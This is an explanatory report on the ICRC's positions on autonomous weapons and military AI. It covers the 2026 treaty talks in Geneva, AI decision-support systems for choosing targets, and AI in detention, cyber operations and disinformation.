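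The GGE's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the last evening In den Bosch let the talks continue past the deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus early the next morning. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and the United States were among the states that had insisted on weakening it. The group deleted the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had called the passages on predictability essential. According to In den Bosch's summary, the report still required that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

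Neither In den Bosch's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions the ICRC's two additions, and the late changes that they and Austria describe went in the opposite direction. The removal of "development" was also a setback for the ICRC, because its proposed ban on targeting people would have applied long before anyone used such a weapon.

The report was still a step forward. For the first time, all the parties agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States said they had long been unable to do. They also agreed that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law. Austria said the result fell well below its expectations but gave negotiators a solid basis to work from.

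### The review conference of November 2026

The UN transcript shows that governments disagreed widely when they met to prepare for the following week's conference. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, mainly to work out how existing law applies. India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria had already said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. It wanted negotiations, as did South Africa, Switzerland and Panama, and France was open to them.

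The ICRC issued a series of appeals before and during the conference, which opened on 16 November. On 12 November the ICRC (2026) published a statement in which Spoljaric urged states not to hand the future of warfare over to machines. Another appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), followed on 18 November.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. Even so, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to do it in one year, the Guardian reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Then the majority gave way step by step in closed meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the changes in the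 wording:

| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
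| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said informally that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text over the week, but reports objections only from Russia in the final hours.

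States have therefore promised to work on a text for two years, but not that it will contain any prohibition. A later CCW meeting would have to decide, again by consensus, whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. A government could arguably keep its promise by attending every session, even if it rejected every draft. States must now elaborate the instrument itself, though, which goes further than the GGE's earlier task of formulating only its elements.

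The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, presented this as a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. The ICRC's judgement is fair, since the agreed task does not include the two additions it proposed in August, though any party may propose them again.

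A mandate to negotiate prohibitions would have settled what the talks were for. Without one, opponents can spend the two years arguing about that. But even with that mandate, Russia and the United States would have kept their veto, because the CCW adopts protocols by consensus. The CCW's parties did negotiate on mines in 1996, and they produced no ban.

### Campaigners, National Societies and neutrality

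The ICRC's demands are close to those of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned on the issue for more than a decade. Both want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulates the rest. The coalition would also ban systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control, while the ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons. These two bans would often cover the same weapons, but the ICRC's is closer to existing rules on indiscriminate attack.

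The ICRC and the coalition differ more in how they deal with governments. Human Rights Watch, which belongs to the coalition, named Russia and the United States when it criticised the September report. In November the ICRC said the conference had failed, but it singled out no state. The Red Cross principle of neutrality bars the ICRC from taking sides in hostilities or political controversies, because it needs the confidence of everyone who is fighting. It works in Ukraine and in Israel and the occupied territories, where it depends on the cooperation of governments that opposed binding rules in Geneva.

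The ICRC can remain neutral while asking for new law that would apply equally to every army. It can also draft articles and comment on others' drafts, as it did in 2024 and 2026. But because it is neutral, the ICRC cannot easily put public pressure on the particular governments blocking a treaty, and it leaves most of that work to campaigners.

National Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies assist their governments in humanitarian work and can approach them about autonomous weapons. At a Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) workshop on these weapons, some National Societies described how they had mobilised governments, and participants showed considerable support for a common Movement position.

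### Inside or outside the CCW

More than a year before the conference, SIPRI (2025) predicted that states would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums. Critics of the CCW now favour replacing it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement", and Løvold concluded that serious states would have to go elsewhere. The Guardian wrote that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly unfair, since the parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, though it deals mainly with clearing up after the fighting.

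One alternative is to use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) recommended this route in August in case consensus failed, and Panama raised it in September. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call a conference if they all agreed to do so. However, the conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so opponents could claim a veto there too.

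The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Willing states could also negotiate among themselves, as happened with mines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not prevent a treaty by either route, though they could refuse to join it.

This is the main argument for staying in the CCW, and some supporters of a treaty accept it. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks because the convention brings together states with different security interests and technological capabilities. South Korea said fragmented efforts would make any rules less effective. Recent events support their concern. Several European countries have left the mine ban treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers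 could lose members for the same reason.

But keeping those powers in the talks also has a drawback. To reach consensus, states removed the language on predictability in September and the reference to prohibitions in November. If the next two years go the same way, the CCW could produce a text that all major armies accept because it doesn't require them to change what they do.

The ICRC preferred the CCW in 2026, but its demand for a treaty does not depend on that forum. Its 2023 appeal named no forum, and it wanted a General Assembly resolution to support the talks in Geneva. Three days after the conference ended, ICRC president Spoljaric argued at the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC has previously worked inside the CCW on blinding lasers and outside it on mines.

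## What does the ICRC say about AI that advises commanders, and about other AI in war?

The ICRC accepts that commanders may use AI to help them choose targets, as long as a person really makes the decision. It has asked states for safeguards on these decision-support systems (DSS) and for further discussion of them, but not for a treaty. The subject is at least as urgent as autonomous weapons. In *Deciding under algorithms*, on the ICRC's blog, Geairon (2026) observed that armies now use AI mainly "upstream of the use of force", to plan attacks, find targets and assess the effects.

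### From data to an approved target

A decision support system combines data such as satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals. Software looks for patterns in the data and produces an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation, for example that a certain building is a weapons store or that a certain man belongs to an armed group. Other tools may estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, or help to choose the weapon. An officer then approves or rejects the proposed target. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, covers these uses and others, including supply chains and decisions on whom to detain and for how long.

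Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders want such tools because they have to combine a lot of information quickly. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a university review, reports from war zones showed by September 2024 that armies were increasingly building AI into decisions on the use of force.

The ICRC treats a decision support system (DSS) separately from an autonomous weapon system (AWS) because an officer can look at each target a DSS proposes and refuse it. The same image-recognition program could support an officer's decisions or, if its output went straight to a missile, form part of an AWS. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit armies from feeding a DSS's target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that target people autonomously.

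### How the position developed

The ICRC set out its general approach to military AI in a 2019 paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, and published an updated version in its journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, in 2021. It called the approach "human-centred", by which it meant paying attention to the people AI may harm and to the legal duties of the people who use it or order its use.

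Three publications in 2024 dealt with DSS in more detail. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* was an expert report, on which the ICRC published separate observations. The second recorded an expert consultation that the ICRC held with the Geneva Academy, a centre for research on IHL and human rights. The third was a report to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent on the challenges of contemporary conflicts, in which the ICRC (2024) set out its own positions. The ICRC already argued there that armies should keep AI out of some tasks, above all the command and control of nuclear weapons. It drew on all this work for the 16 "preliminary recommendations" on DSS attached to its 2025 submission.

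The ICRC made those recommendations as an institution, but signed posts on its *Humanitarian Law and Policy* blog are better read as their authors' views, even when the authors work for the ICRC. In *Algorithms of war*, two ICRC advisers, Stewart and Hinds (2023), questioned whether AI that supports decisions would reduce civilian harm and whether a faster tempo was a benefit. Zhou and Greipl (2024) opened a series of posts with *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, warning that the way these systems work could erode human judgement. Zhou is an ICRC legal adviser, and Greipl is a researcher at the Geneva Academy. The series also included outside critics such as the political theorist Schwarz (2024), who argued in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* that the growing use of DSS in war called the current approach to governing military AI into question.

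Spoljaric applied the principle of human control to more than weapons in her speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. The speech's full title, the ICRC's *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), is broad enough to include a decision-support system (DSS). At the same debate, Guterres said that algorithms were reportedly shaping more and more life-and-death decisions, and that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

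### What can go wrong before an officer approves a strike?

War makes good data hard to get. Enemies deceive, and they change their tactics once fighting starts, so training data can go out of date within weeks. A system might learn that trucks driving at night carry weapons, and keep flagging them after the fighters have switched to motorcycles and only bakers still drive trucks at night. Biases in the data can also lead a system to treat, for example, young men of one ethnic group as suspicious. Such errors threaten the principle of distinction, because the officer starts from a false picture of who is a fighter. The ICRC recommends data that represent the place of use, including where civilians live and how they move. It also wants developers to test a decision support system against enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour, and to test it again whenever its use changes.

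Even with good data, the opacity of machine learning is a problem. An officer who sees only a man's score cannot tell whether it rests on a photograph of him with a rocket launcher or on his calls to a cousin. That makes it harder to fulfil the duty to verify targets. If one system's output feeds into another, a single mistake can also spread through the whole planning process. The ICRC asks developers to show users how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight the software gives to different data and how old the data are. It asks them only to "maximize" this transparency, though it regards the same opacity in an AWS as a reason for a ban.

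Officers may also trust the machine too much, even when other information casts doubt on its output. This automation bias is stronger under stress. It may cause an officer to fail in the duty to take precautions, for example by overlooking a report that the suspect is a doctor. The ICRC recommends training users to recognise the bias and testing how people behave with the system. It also says that users must never base a legal assessment on a DSS alone and must check its output against all other intelligence reasonably available. This check helps only if the other intelligence is independent. An officer might, for example, treat an analyst's report as a second source when it draws on the same phone records as the software.

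Speed makes all of these problems worse. If a DSS proposes targets faster than the staff can check them, commanders have a reason to cut the checks short. They have less time to weigh the expected civilian harm, or to notice that they must cancel an attack. The ICRC's remedy is "tactical patience", which may mean deliberately slowing down at certain points. This is sensible, but it would take away part of the advantage for which armies bought the system, and the ICRC says only that they "should consider" it.

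### One name and one minute

An example with invented numbers shows how these problems combine. A DSS monitors 100,000 adults in a district, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians, so its list has 900 fighters and 990 civilians. Because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1 in the district, they make up more than half of the list even though the software classifies 99 per cent of them correctly.

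An officer now receives one name from the list, with a location and the score "high", and has one minute before the man leaves the building. In that minute the officer must judge whether the man is a lawful target, whether he is wounded or surrendering, who else is in the building and whether the harm to them would be excessive. If there is doubt about whether the man is a civilian, the law presumes that he is.

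A minute may be enough if the officer's team has followed the man for days and needs the DSS only to locate him. But if the officer has only the score, the ICRC's rule against relying on a DSS alone means not approving the attack. If officers approve every name, their review changes nothing, and 52 per cent of the people they approve for attack are civilians.

Suppose instead that officers spend 20 minutes on each name, and that this lets them catch four out of five mistakes without rejecting any fighters. They then approve 198 civilians for attack instead of 990, and civilians make up about 18 per cent of the approved names. But the checks take 630 hours, compared with about 32 at a minute each. The protection comes from the officers' time, which the DSS was supposed to save. Even then, a commander who knew these error rates could hardly claim to have removed the doubt about each person.

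### Could a DSS spare civilians?

Defenders of these systems can reply that an officer without a DSS may also have only a minute, and would know less. The ICRC accepts part of this argument. It says that careful use of AI may improve compliance with IHL by letting staff analyse information faster and more completely. Some armies already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the estimate as one source when they judge proportionality. In cities, AI could probably help collect public information about where civilians are. It could also help a commander choose the weapon that would harm them least. The ICRC wants states to build tools specifically to protect civilians, such as software that tracks where civilians are and alerts troops, or that recognises protective emblems like the red cross.

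The ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, sounded much more sceptical in a later speech to the Security Council, *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield*. She recalled that promoters had once advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She said that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts had brought civilians "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes.

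This history is a good reason to demand evidence from people who promise more humane wars. But Droege's comparison does not show what AI contributed to the devastation, which also depends on how much civilian harm commanders accept and which weapons they use. Neither Droege nor the ICRC, in its submission, gave casualty figures for strikes with and without a DSS. In *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?*, on the ICRC's blog, Harper (2024) also set out the counter-argument that decisions made with AI can be as bad as human ones, or worse.

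Figures on the precision of single strikes also would not show whether a DSS reduces total civilian deaths. If it halved the civilian deaths per strike but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Droege made a similar point when she said that new technologies had accelerated and amplified destruction. The tools the ICRC wants for protecting civilians largely avoid this problem, because warning an army that a school is full, for example, does not give it another target.

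### Does a human signature satisfy the law?

In the ICRC's view, someone who launches an attack based solely on the output of a decision-support system is "a human rubber stamp" and has not used all the information reasonably available to assess whether the attack is lawful.

This is a convincing reading of the law, but it is hard to enforce, because the record of an approval looks the same whether the officer studied the case for an hour or clicked at once. The ICRC says that armies "must" preserve human judgement, check other sources and carry out legal reviews that take automation bias into account. But it says only that armies and developers "should" provide most of the things that make judgement possible, including clear interfaces, realistic tests and training. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour.

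The ICRC recommends reviews after operations to examine how users responded to the decision support system, and wants armies to suspend it if they find problems with its reliability, safety or legal compliance. Such reviews could expose rubber-stamping. If officers almost never reject a proposal, either the system is almost always right or they aren't really checking. But the ICRC does not ask for outsiders to do the reviews or for armies to publish them.

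### Why not a treaty?

The ICRC still wants a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but on military AI more broadly, Droege asked states for "structured discussions" in the Security Council and the General Assembly. That request is modest, given that the title of Droege's speech calls for regulation. The ICRC does not rule out new law on decision-support systems, and says that states can add legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures "where necessary", depending on the use.

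The ICRC does not give one overall reason for treating DSS and AWS differently, but its arguments suggest several. A person who uses a DSS can still assess each attack as existing law requires, while the user of an AWS has to do so without knowing the specific target. The term DSS also covers many kinds of tools, including software that orders spare parts, so banning all of them would make no sense. And the ICRC wants to keep the uses that may protect civilians.

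These are good reasons not to ban DSS, but weaker reasons to leave them without binding rules. The ICRC wants a treaty on AWS partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of them. States could just as easily disagree about how much checking an officer can feasibly do in one minute. The two subjects also overlap. If a treaty banned anti-personnel AWS, an army could have an officer approve each target within seconds and claim that the weapon was no longer autonomous. To prevent this, states would have to define in the treaty what counts as human intervention, or agree on separate rules for DSS.

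Governments also discuss these questions at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the 2023 summit the Netherlands launched a global commission, GC REAIM, whose *Responsible by Design* (2025) gives guidance on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI. The ICRC has addressed its main requests to the UN, and neither its 2025 submission nor Droege's speech mentions the summits. The UN's work on military AI is still at an early stage. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked Guterres to collect views on it, and the ICRC wrote its submission in response. The Security Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

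### Detention, cyber operations and false information

The ICRC is also concerned about the use of DSS in detention. Droege called the idea of algorithms making detention decisions "Kafkaesque". The ICRC insists that human authorities must decide whether to detain someone and for how long, since age, health and other individual circumstances matter. It also wants guards to stay in direct contact with detainees. A camera system might detect a fight, but guards who talk to prisoners every day are more likely to learn that one of them has stopped eating.

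In cyber operations, AI can find weaknesses in software, develop ways to exploit them and carry out attacks by itself. The ICRC fears that such attacks could spread to civilian infrastructure or escalate out of control. It has asked states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools or whether these tools need additional limits. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* also reports this request. The ICRC raises the possibility of new law more directly for cyber tools than for DSS.

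Generative AI adds the problem of fake text, audio, photographs and video that people increasingly struggle to tell from the real thing. The ICRC worries about content that encourages violence, causes lasting psychological harm or keeps people from essential services. A fake evacuation order, for instance, could send families onto a road under fire. False information can also disrupt the work of humanitarian organisations. The ICRC recommends, in fairly general terms, that states apply existing international law and respect the protection it gives to civilians.

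In 2023, a Global Advisory Board convened by the ICRC on digital threats in armed conflict published its own report, advising states, warring parties, technology companies and humanitarian organisations. The ICRC has also adopted a policy on using AI in its humanitarian work, which involves handling sensitive information about detainees and missing people.
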